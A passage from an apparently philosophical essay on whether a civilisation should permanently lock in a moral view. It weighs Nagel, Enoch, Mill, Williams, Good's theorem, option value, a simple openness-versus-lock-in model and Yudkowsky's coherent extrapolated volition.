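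It is hard to say which moral disputes meet these conditions, and Nagel admits that he has no general test. He thinks arguments about welfare payments do, but arguments about abortion, sexual conduct and killing animals for food may end in a clash of personal convictions. Someone who regards factory farming as an atrocity is unlikely to accept that her opposition to it is like a private faith, and she can point out that opponents of slavery were once told the same thing.

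Joseph Raz also challenged the basic idea, objecting that Nagel had not shown why someone with good grounds for a belief must treat it as a mere belief when she enters politics. Nagel himself gave up this part of the argument in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), though he kept looking for a way to defend toleration. Matthias Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that ordinary people may be unable to find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate, because an injustice that is hard to detect can make it illegitimate. This might help a defender of lock-in, since it suggests that a government could be acting rightly even if its subjects could not confirm it. But it also means that a government could be acting wrongly without anyone being able to tell, which is a reason not to let it act irreversibly.

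Part of Nagel's proposal counts especially strongly against lock-in, even if we can't say exactly which disputes meet his conditions. He requires anyone who uses power to be ready to discover, through other people's criticism, that they are wrong. A government could meet this requirement on the day it locked in M. But it would go on coercing people after their criticism could no longer change anything, and by Nagel's standard that coercion would no longer be justified.

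Nagel's argument is about making people act against their will. Rulers who could design later generations to approve of M might say that it doesn't apply to them, since those generations would be willing. But the rulers would have produced that willingness, so it could not count as independent support for M. Nagel's argument would then protect, at most, the people who objected before the change.

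### Standing one's ground

Nagel's position can seem to ask too much of people with strong moral beliefs. The philosopher David Enoch defends a more assertive attitude in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He begins with conflicts between preferences. If two friends plan to spend an afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, neither should insist on her choice merely because it is hers. They should take turns, toss a coin or find something they both like.

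Moral disagreements are different from conflicts of preference. If one friend wants to spend the afternoon at a dogfight and the other thinks this would be cruel, the second has no reason to agree to a coin toss. She may stand her ground, much as she might if they disagreed about which road was safe and she had good reason to think her friend's led off a cliff. Enoch uses this contrast to argue for moral realism. If moral judgements were only preferences, we would have to treat our own as just one among others, and he thinks we clearly don't have to.

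*Against Public Reason* (2015) applies a similar thought to arguments like Nagel's. A woman who opposes dogfights usually reasons that they are cruel, not that she believes they are cruel and her beliefs ought to prevail. If we insist on describing her reason as an appeal to her own belief, we replace it with one she never gave, and unsurprisingly the replacement looks weak.

Enoch seems right about this, so we can't reject lock-in simply by saying that fairness always requires us to treat our own moral view as no better than anyone else's. But standing one's ground is a response to a particular disagreement, based on the evidence available at the time. The woman who refuses to go to the dogfight can still listen to her friend, and if he shows her that the event is really a dog show, she will reconsider and go. To lock in her refusal, she would have to make sure that no later discovery could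 change her mind.

Lock-in would also stop everyone else from standing their ground. If people may act on their honest judgement when they disagree about morality, so may people in the year 3000. A defender of lock-in could reply that this permission holds only for people whose judgement is correct. But Enoch's examples show only that conviction backed by good reasons can justify refusing to compromise, not that it can justify removing another person's ability to object.

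Urgency explains much of why we admire people who stand firm. A nurse who is sure that a prescribed dose would kill her patient should refuse to give it, even if the doctor outranks her and there is no time to convince him. It does not follow that she should abolish the system by which other staff check her doses. She has to act on her own judgement because the decision cannot wait, but most decisions about what people should believe for ever can be delayed.

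### What permanence does to a true view

The fourth premise is that the downsides of locking in M are acceptable. The best-known reasons for doubting this are in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility, because the opinion may be true and they decide the question for everyone by refusing to let others hear it. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and most humane rulers in history. Marcus persecuted Christians because he sincerely thought their religion would break society apart.

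Mill expected the objection that governments have to act on their best judgement without claiming to be infallible, as they do when they collect taxes or go to war. He replied that there is a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it despite every chance to, and assuming it true in order to prevent people from refuting it. He thought we can rely on our best-supported beliefs only because the whole world has a standing invitation to prove them wrong. If he is right, the adherents of M would give up part of their grounds for confidence by making M permanent. They could still say that M had survived every challenge before the lock-in, but the period when it was open to challenge would become a smaller part of its history with each century.

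James Fitzjames Stephen objected in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that people can be rationally certain of many things whether or not others are free to deny them. A law against denying that London Bridge exists would be foolish, but lawmakers would not have to be infallible to pass it, and the evidence that the bridge exists would be as good as before. Some moral claims may be like this. We don't seem to need anyone to defend the torture of children in order to know that it is wrong. Mill's first argument is therefore strongest against locking in the disputed parts of a moral view, which are the parts its adherents most want to protect.

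Mill's second argument applies even if M is entirely true. He thought that when nobody challenges a belief, people forget the reasons for it and eventually much of what it means. The belief becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He cited Christians of his own day who sincerely repeated that the poor are blessed and that one should love one's neighbour as oneself, but judged their conduct by the customs of their class.

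People's attitudes to slavery suggest that Mill exaggerated. Almost nobody now defends slavery, yet most people's opposition to it is far from lifeless. Mill also accepted that people would stop disputing more and more truths as humanity improved, and he wanted teachers to make up for the loss by arranging artificial debates, like those in Plato's dialogues. A society that had locked in M could do this, and could train skilled advocates for every rival view. But it could not easily meet Mill's further demand that people hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, because a successful lock-in would leave no such people.

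Forgetting the reasons for a belief does most harm when people have to apply it to something new. Someone who knows that slavery is wrong, but not why, may be unable to say whether it is also wrong to make prisoners work without pay, or to hold labourers to debts they can never repay.

### A true view that people misapply

A reader of Finnveden and colleagues' work on lock-in described a case in which the same problem ruins an entire civilisation. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism, on which wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, is true, and a civilisation has locked it in. Its engineers have filled large regions of space with a material designed to maximise pleasure. An AI system then finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is convincing because of a flaw in how everyone in this civilisation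 reasons, and the new design actually produces something other than pleasure.

Suppose the old material produces 100 units of pleasure in total. The engineers measure pleasure by a physical signal that had always accompanied it, but the new material gives off twice as much of the signal and produces a tenth of the pleasure. Once they have replaced everything, their instruments read 200 units when the true figure is 10. The lock-in has worked as its founders intended, because nobody has abandoned utilitarianism, yet the civilisation has lost 90 percent of what utilitarians care about.

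The founders might try to prevent this by locking in the original material instead of the general aim of producing pleasure. But they may have been wrong about that material as well, and if a far better one were possible, their successors could never use it. Their successors could also accept a bad argument about how to produce as much of the material as possible.

Another option is to forbid the kind of reasoning that could lead people astray. Finnveden suggested that a very conservative civilisation could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. It may also be impossible to separate technological work cleanly from philosophy, because new technology often raises philosophical questions. For example, engineers who want to build a better source of pleasure have to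 ask what pleasure is.

A civilisation that allowed such questions could check its answers. Finnveden proposed repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review each argument. This works well against independent mistakes. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10 percent chance of missing an error, the chance that a majority will miss it is below 1 percent. But if they share a flaw that makes them all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 10 percent, and adding more reviewers with that flaw would not reduce it. To catch a shared mistake, a civilisation needs people who think differently, including some who doubt things that everyone else takes for granted.

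Finnveden guessed that competent civilisations that tried to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a clear right answer, because many open-minded people with unlimited time would find it hard to stay wrong for ever. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views.

The founders could try to combine the two by closing the question of whether pleasure is the only good while leaving open what pleasure is and how to produce it. People probably could not keep these questions apart. Someone who studies what pleasure is will soon ask whether pleasure based on a delusion is as good as any other, and an honest answer might be that something besides pleasure matters. If the authorities stop the inquiry there, they may also keep researchers from discovering that the new material is a fraud.

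Keeping a civilisation safely utilitarian could then prevent a great deal of pleasure. Suppose that the only reliable way to do so is to forbid so much inquiry that the civilisation produces only 1 percent of the pleasure it otherwise could. A utilitarian should then prefer open inquiry as long as it gave people more than a 1 percent chance of remaining utilitarians and getting the science right, even if a future that abandoned utilitarianism would be worth nothing.

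## Moral uncertainty and the value of keeping options open

Unlike the utilitarian civilisation in that example, which started with the right moral view, people deciding whether to lock in a view can't assume that theirs is right. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably guilty of something terrible that hardly anyone has noticed. If he is right, locking in our present values would risk making that wrong permanent.

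Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it is serious, happens on a huge scale and involves much of society. His main examples are slavery and the Holocaust. He thinks people can take part in a catastrophe while sincerely believing they are doing good, as some Nazis probably did. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but their lives were still moral disasters. Williams is writing for moral realists, but an anti-realist can accept a weaker version of his worry, that people may be doing things they would condemn if they were wiser and better informed.

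### Two reasons to expect an unnoticed moral error

One argument for moral uncertainty comes from history. Almost every society we know of has oppressed people because of their sex, race, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or routinely tortured prisoners. Many of those responsible were proud of what they did. Williams notes that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if our present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it would be naive to assume that we live at such a special moment, because the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

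Recognising the crimes of earlier societies shows that we have learned something, but not how much we still have to learn. A critic might reply that we can list those crimes only because our judgement has improved, so they are a poor guide to our own errors. Similarly, the record of doctors who practised bloodletting is a poor guide to that of a doctor who understands why it killed patients. Williams answers that the Romans could have said the same. They congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, unlike the barbarians, and this was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves.

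The critic is partly right. If each generation corrects some errors and adds few new ones, we should expect to be wrong about less than the Romans were. But this gives little support to lock-in, because the improvement depended on people changing their values. If the Romans had locked in their values after abolishing human sacrifice, they would have kept slavery for ever.

The critic's reply also assumes that the changes were improvements. A society whose values had changed at random would disapprove of its ancestors just as much, since it would judge them by its current values. Still, when two societies contradict each other about whether slavery is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. There have been many such contradictions, so false moral views must have been common, whichever societies held them.

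Williams's other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong, and small doubts add up, as they did for a moral view made of 50 claims. Our society might face fifteen independent moral questions, such as how to treat prisoners, foreigners and the very poor. If you are 95 percent confident that its practices aren't catastrophic on each question, you should be only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, confident that they aren't catastrophic on any of them.

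Caution doesn't solve this, because a society can be badly wrong in either direction on many questions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States had by 2015 allowed about a million murders a year for four decades. If consciousness is what matters, and pigs have even a hundredth as much of it as people, killing a hundred million American pigs a year may be a catastrophe. But if fetuses don't matter morally, society may be wrongly pressing about a million women a year to continue accidental pregnancies that disrupt their lives.

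The figure of 46 percent assumes that the fifteen questions are independent. Williams points out that some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, which makes at least one mistake more likely. If all fifteen excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 75 percent instead of 54. But if a single flaw in our reasoning would make us wrong about all fifteen questions, and we would otherwise be right about all of them, there would be a 5 percent chance of fifteen catastrophes and a 95 percent chance of none.

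Some of these catastrophes would come from mistakes about facts, such as whether fish can suffer. People could correct these mistakes without giving up their basic principles.

Williams gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid. The American Congress passed it in 1861, hoping to keep the slave states in the Union. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and changed the amendment process to stop anyone from reversing this. The states did not ratify it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong.

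### The value of free information

The possibility of being wrong is a reason to keep options open only if people can expect to learn something by waiting. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains a proof about when learning helps, which I. J. Good published in 1967 and Frank Ramsey had partly anticipated in unpublished notes from the 1920s. Good proved that getting free information before a decision never lowers the decision's expected utility (the value of an act's possible results, averaged according to how probable they are) for someone who will respond rationally to what she learns. The information raises expected utility if it might change what she does.

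Imagine a town deciding whether to keep fishing. Fishing is worth 10 if fish can't suffer and −30 if they can, and stopping is worth 0. The townspeople are 80 percent confident that fish can't suffer. If they decide now, fishing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so they would keep fishing. If a free study could first settle whether fish can suffer, they would fish only if fish can't, and their expected utility would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

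The general proof compares two quantities. Let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of an act A, given that a study has produced the result e. Then

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(A | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(A | e),

where maxₐ picks the best of the available acts. The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing before. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

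Good's proof assumes that gathering the information doesn't spoil the choice. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works, using it up. The proof also assumes that the person is certain she will learn properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The theorem gives this prisoner no reason to want the experiment.

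The theorem requires surprisingly little else about how a person's beliefs change. Skyrms reports that Paul Graves extended it to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain, which is all that most moral arguments can do. Skyrms then shows that, under standard assumptions about decisions, it is enough if the person regards the coming change as learning. Roughly, her credence in a claim q, on the supposition that she will later have credence x in it, must now be x:

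P(q | P_later(q) = x) = x.

Someone who fears value drift doesn't expect changes in other people's values to meet this condition. She may think that slavery is wrong and worry that propaganda will convince her grandchildren otherwise. Imagining them 90 percent confident that slavery is acceptable doesn't make her any more inclined to accept it. Good's theorem therefore gives her no reason to leave the choice to them.

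Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even where its assumptions seem harmless. They think the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information is rational only as a way of doing that. This fits moral inquiry well, since a society that funds philosophers and debating clubs but would never change a law in response to them gets no better decisions from keeping the debate open.

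### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Information is worth more when a choice can't be undone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this can be a reason to delay even for someone who isn't especially risk-averse. The benefit of keeping a choice open in order to learn is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics, where "option value" already means something else. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with the example of a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming.

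Suppose farmland is worth 50 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 30 in the first period. In the second, it has a 40 percent chance of being worth 120, perhaps because a plant there turns out to cure a disease, and a 60 percent chance of being worth 10. People will know which it is by the start of the second period.

| Choice now | Total if the forest proves valuable | Total if it does not | Expected value |
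|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Promise to preserve it for ever | 150 | 40 | 84 |
| Keep it for now and decide later | 150 | 80 | 108 |

Keeping the forest for now is worth 108, which is 8 more than clearing it, the next best option. That difference is the quasi-option value of keeping it for now. Someone who compared only clearing the forest with preserving it for ever would clear it, but either choice would end the opportunity to use what people learn.

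Locking in a moral view resembles clearing the forest because it is irreversible in practice and, as Williams's arguments show, its results are uncertain. But as the OECD chapter points out, delay has this kind of value only if people can learn in the meantime.

Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fails if people can learn what the land is worth only by developing some of it. Some moral knowledge may be like this, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule only by living under it. That is a reason to try a rule out, but people can do so, even for fifty years, without making it permanent.

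Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of delaying action on climate change, which avoids unrecoverable spending but allows permanent warming. A society that waits before locking in its values may find that a rival has locked in worse ones, or that its own have drifted. Option value is therefore one consideration among several, and it may not be the largest. The chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but that accounting for it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

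### Learning about one's own values

These results were designed mainly for people who know what they want but are unsure about the facts. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) try to prove a similar result for people who are unsure about their values. They argue that, under broad conditions, a rational person should expect to do better by refining her values before she acts.

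In their view, a plan usually covers several more specific acts that the planner hasn't yet told apart. A woman may plan to help the poor and value this plan at 10. With more thought, she would distinguish giving money from giving advice, and would value one at 14 and the other at 6. She doesn't yet know which she would value more, and without further reflection she is equally likely to do either. Her estimate of 10 is correct on average, but if she reflects first, she can choose the act worth 14.

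More formally, let A be one of the best acts she can currently identify, and let U₀(A) be the value she gives it. Refinement divides A into two more specific acts, to which she will assign the values u₁ and u₂ after reflection. Let q be the probability, once she has reflected, that she does the one worth u₁, given that she does A. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

- U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. Her present valuation equals the valuation she expects to have after reflection. They call this the refinement reflection principle.
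- P(u₁ ≠ u₂) > 0. She thinks that reflection might reveal a difference in value between the two specific acts.

They also assume that reflection is free and that q is neither 0 nor 1. The proof is then short. The larger of two numbers is never less than an average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ. So

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U₀(A),

and the best option after reflection has a higher expected value than the best option before it. This is an expectation, so she may also be disappointed, for instance by learning that neither way of helping is worth more than 5.

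Reflection normally takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each round takes the same amount and the expected gains steadily shrink, a person should stop when the next gain is worth less than the time and effort it takes. If successive rounds gain 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the time and effort for each is equivalent to a loss of 1.5, she should reflect three times and then act. This doesn't support lock-in, because a person who stops for this reason can start reflecting again if something new comes up.

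London and Mohseni argue that refinement can also help with dilemmas and conflicts. In one of their examples, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds and the baker that he mainly wants the rind, so each can have nearly everything they want. Some moral conflicts may be like this. But London and Mohseni admit that their result for conflicts fails if both sides are sure that any gain for one will remain a loss for the other, as in chess. Two churches that each want every child in the country to belong only to them may be in that position.

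The theorem supports less openness than its title might suggest. The woman gains because she notices a better way to carry out her plan. Suppose she discovers instead that helping the poor is worth only 3, however she does it. Then u₁ and u₂ are equal, and the theorem doesn't apply. She might still gain by switching to a different plan, but Good's theorem already covers that kind of benefit. London and Mohseni therefore give stronger reasons for working out what a moral view requires in detail than for asking whether the view is true.

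The theorem also excludes the changes that supporters of lock-in fear most. It covers people who specify more precisely what they already endorse, but not experiences that transform what someone wants. The reflection principle excludes these changes too, because someone who expects cruel propaganda to reshape her values doesn't think her later valuations will be right on average. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that she should welcome them. It also applies only to a person or institution that reflects and then chooses by its own refined values, whereas in a civilisation the people who benefit from openness may not share the values of those who left the choice open.

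### When openness is better than lock-in

A simple model with invented numbers can include both learning and drift. Someone has credence p that her moral view, M, is true. She counts a future in which people follow the true view as worth 1 and any other future as worth 0. If she locks in M, the expected value is simply p. If she leaves the future open and M is true, people will keep it with probability a. If M is false, they will replace it with the true view with probability b. Openness is therefore worth

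pa + (1 − p)b.

Lock-in is better when p is larger than this, which is the same as saying that

p/(1 − p) > b/(1 − a).

The condition is equivalent to p(1 − a) > (1 − p)b. The left side is the chance that M is true and people would abandon it. The right side is the chance that M is false and people would find the truth. So she should lock in M only if she thinks free people are more likely to lose a true view than to correct a false one.

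The table shows the results for p = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The last column adds a further loss of 1 if she makes a false view permanent.

| Chance that free people keep a true view (a) | Openness | Lock-in | Lock-in with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without the extra loss, the better choice changes when a is 0.875. Someone who is 80 percent confident in M should therefore favour openness if she thinks the risk of losing a true view is 10 percent, and lock-in if she thinks it is 30 percent. That risk would be hard to estimate accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

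The extra loss makes openness better in both rows, but only because it applies to lock-in alone. This is reasonable if an open society that still has a false view has some chance of escaping it later. If its mistakes would last just as long, the same loss should apply to openness. With a = 0.7, openness would then be worth 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, and lock-in would again be better. So a critic who relies on how terrible a permanent mistake would be also has to show that open societies can recover from their mistakes.

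Someone who is certain of M has p = 1, so lock-in is worth 1 and openness is worth a. She should prefer lock-in unless drift is impossible. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If p is 0.99 and b is 0.5, she should leave the future open only if the risk of losing a true view is below about half a percent. A critic will not persuade her by pointing out how much later generations might learn, because she thinks they have almost nothing to learn about M. The critic has to persuade her that her confidence is too high.

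Someone who is 95 percent confident of her answer to each of Williams's fifteen questions may feel almost certain of her values as a whole, but she should be only 46 percent confident that they contain no catastrophic mistake. If p is 0.46 and b is still 0.5, openness is better unless the risk of losing a true view is above about 59 percent. The model treats a view that is wrong about one thing as worthless. This undervalues a view with a small flaw, though less so if the flaw is comparable to slavery.

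Openness is worth much less if moral change is unrelated to the truth. Suppose there are ten possible moral views and people have a one in ten chance of ending up with the true one, whichever view they start with. Then a and b are both 0.1, so openness is worth only 0.1. Anyone whose credence in M is above 0.1 would do better to lock it in.

People will also tend to estimate a and b by the standards of the view they hold. A conservative Catholic and a secular liberal might agree about every date and every vote in the history of divorce law. But the Catholic estimates that a is low because she sees people abandoning a true view, while the liberal estimates that b is high because she sees people correcting a false one. They could partly avoid this by looking at how people changed their minds, since both might agree to give less weight to changes that people made under threat or after a government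 had hidden evidence from them.

The model also assumes that following the true view is worth the same whichever view is true. If the alternative to M would make the future more than 2.4 times as valuable, staying open is better even when p is 0.8, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5. But there may be no common measure for comparing the two values. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, while people who believe in strict duties don't add anything up, so it is unclear how much wellbeing would balance a broken promise. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least on the existing theories of how such people should decide. So someone who can't compare the stakes between moral views can't simply rely on the rule that free information never hurts. London and Mohseni's work on dilemmas may sometimes help, because reflection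 can reveal an option that is best by both standards.

Finally, the model leaves out the option of waiting a century and then locking in whatever people have learned. As with the forest, this may be better than deciding now, but only if the values of the people who decide later haven't drifted.

### Evidence on whether moral change follows reasons

Crusaders and inquisitors destroyed Catharism without winning the argument, so power explains some moral change. It is harder to tell how often people change their moral views for good reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to recognise moral improvement, and *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) reviews several criteria they have used.

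Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the popular idea that moral progress often happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs. Its defenders sometimes argue that reasoning is a powerful cause of moral change in general, and that it explains particular episodes in history. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the available evidence doesn't support the assumptions behind either argument, and that we currently have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Reasoning may still be powerful, but nobody can justify a confident estimate of b. Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and sees little reason to expect it to do more in future.

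Research on public opinion gives more reason for optimism about the influence of arguments, though not about experts. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a study of 74 issues, in which opinions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster. Pontus Strimling, one of the researchers, says support for gay rights grew so quickly because arguments for same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while arguments against it appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on voluntary euthanasia has changed more slowly because both sides have strong arguments of the kind that persuade most people.

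*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) calls this explanation moral argument theory and adds liberty to the concerns that drive change. Some experimental evidence supports it. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment with 375 people in which participants were given moral arguments about nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives.

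Survey data on discussion fit the theory less well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) used two large American surveys to compare people who often discuss politics with people who seldom do. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, but there was little association among conservatives. Discussion may make liberals more liberal, or committed liberals may just enjoy talking about politics.

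Together, these studies are moderate evidence that moral opinion does not change only through force or luck. People seem to respond to arguments, and the kind of argument helps predict the direction of change. But a persuasive argument need not be a good one. A liberal can say that concerns about harm and fairness win because they are the best moral reasons, and that people are correcting their errors. A conservative who thinks that purity and authority matter just as much will say that most people fail to respond to half of morality, and that free debate will slowly lead them away from the truth. The liberal will then estimate a high *b* and the conservative a low *a* from the same experiment. The research can't settle which of them is right, because it measures which arguments persuade people, not which ones should.

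In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) suggests instead that moral norms are often responses to the problems of living together. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, when people had begun to worry about the environment. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s, and the English no longer think that being born outside marriage is shameful. If Hopster is right, a moral view can stop working because circumstances have changed, even if it was never false. So even people who doubt that there is any moral truth to discover have a reason to keep moral views open to change. But circumstances can also change values for the worse. A society facing constant war may come to admire obedience and cruelty because they help it survive.

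This evidence is not enough to estimate a and b precisely, but people can influence both. In the model, raising a from 0.7 to 0.9 was enough to make openness the better choice. Someone who fears value drift can therefore try to prevent propaganda and keep accurate records of why people came to hold M. These measures would make a true view harder to lose without making a false one permanent. To raise b, Williams recommends treating intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority and building a society that can change course quickly once it discovers a mistake. For example, he suggests that legislatures write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

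He thinks a society might have to accept less privacy, a lower standard of living or less care for the dying if this would speed up moral progress, because an unnoticed catastrophe could be as bad as slavery. He concedes that such measures could themselves turn out to be mistakes, so later generations would need to be able to reverse them.

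## Whether present values have authority over later ones

Keeping options open is useful only if people have something to learn. A moral realist can hope that later generations will discover moral truths we have missed. If there are no such truths, it is less clear what later generations could discover, and someone who holds a moral view may wonder why she should leave them room to change it.

### The anti-realist argument for lock-in

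An anti-realist could argue as follows:

1. No moral claim is true independently of what people value.
2. So the only standard I can use to judge a change in values is what I value now.
3. By that standard, no change away from my present values can be an improvement.
4. So I should prevent such changes.

She needs to claim less than someone who wants to lock in the truth. Williams's history of moral catastrophes doesn't seem to count against her position, because she doesn't claim to have found the right answer where the Romans failed. She can admit that the Romans could have used the same argument.

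But the anti-realist gives up a defence available to someone who locks in a true view, which is that later people would have been wrong to abandon it. If her values are the standard for her simply because she holds them, then the values of people in the year 3000 are the standard for them for the same reason. She may still want to control what they value, but anti-realism gives her values no authority over theirs.

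The third premise also assumes that a person's values are already settled, which they rarely are. For example, a pacifist who wants above all to do what is right can give up her pacifism and still improve by her own standard.

The main reply to the argument is that many people treat what they would want after reflection as their real standard, rather than what they want today. An anti-realist of this kind can be wrong about her values, so she has much the same reason for caution as a realist. If she locks in her present view, she might make permanent something she would have rejected after thinking it through.

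The reply doesn't work for everyone. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) describes someone who is buying a birthday present for their partner, but suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this person would spend the money differently now. They suspect that most people would find this sort of reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard the person it turned them into as alien and unwelcome. Someone who doesn't care what she would think after reflection can keep the third premise. Her critics then have to appeal to other things she cares about, or to the interests of the people she wants to bind.

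### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that an extremely powerful AI should aim at what people would collectively want on reflection. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B.

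Someone's volition can also differ from what they want for reasons other than ignorance of the facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting Steve's victims, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever considered it. Yudkowsky therefore thinks killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

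Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and should act where these wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests, for example, that nearly all humans might agree in wanting the AI not to turn them into paperclips. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made.

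He also thought it should take much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but not to make people fill their lives with it now.

Yudkowsky harshly criticised people who wanted to program a few great moral principles into an AI without asking what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones. Under his proposal, the AI would replace itself with something people preferred, or shut down, if they would on reflection reject being governed by their extrapolated wishes. An anti-realist who accepted this would protect a way of developing her values rather than the values themselves.

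However, somebody has to write the first definition of volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable results. If they did, the programmers' choice of definition would shape future values much as a list of principles would, but its influence would be harder to notice.

People could also misuse the idea, as Yudkowsky recognised. He wrote that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. A government that wanted to lock in its ideology could easily claim that its citizens would agree if they were wiser. This would be very hard to disprove, because the wiser citizens don't exist.

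### Different routes of reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that reflection can supply a standard with the authority that realists give to moral truth. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would do this to you. Should your idealised self have read it? After reading it, you would say that it had helped you see more clearly, but to you now it looks like brainwashing.

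In a stranger case, Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. He may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or his tastes may simply have become alien.

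It is hard to settle such cases by choosing the method of reflection that people favour now. People are often torn about how to reflect, and some would choose a method that fixed their beliefs very early and kept them ignorant. Choosing the method they would favour after reflection is circular. Even successful brainwashing might leave its victims convinced that it was the right way to improve their judgement. Carlsmith writes that "Self-ratification is too cheap", and Lewis made the same complaint about immodest methods of reasoning.

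He hopes that different methods might lead to similar results, or at least rule out the same bad ones, but he doesn't count on it. He concludes that neither the world nor any hypothetical self can determine what a person should value unless she chooses to let it, and that at some point she has to decide for herself.

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists many things that could affect the result of reflection, such as which argument a person met first or whom she talked to. Years of thinking alone could make her lonely, and comfortable surroundings might take away the desperation that had once made her devote herself to relieving other people's suffering. She would have to decide how to deal with each of these influences, and in doing so she would already be deciding what kind of thinker to become.

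This makes Gloor sympathetic to people who keep their convictions. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which one athlete can reasonably take to mean running marathons well and another to mean sprinting well. Someone who has settled on marathons needn't reopen the question just because sprinters exist. If there is no single correct answer, by switching she would give up a goal she has good reason to keep.

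An anti-realist can therefore stick to her moral view without claiming that everyone would share it after enough thought. But sticking to a view doesn't require making it impossible to give up later. The marathon runner should still be able to change sports if her knees give out, or if she discovers that she took up running only to please her father.

### Whether reflection leads people to the same place

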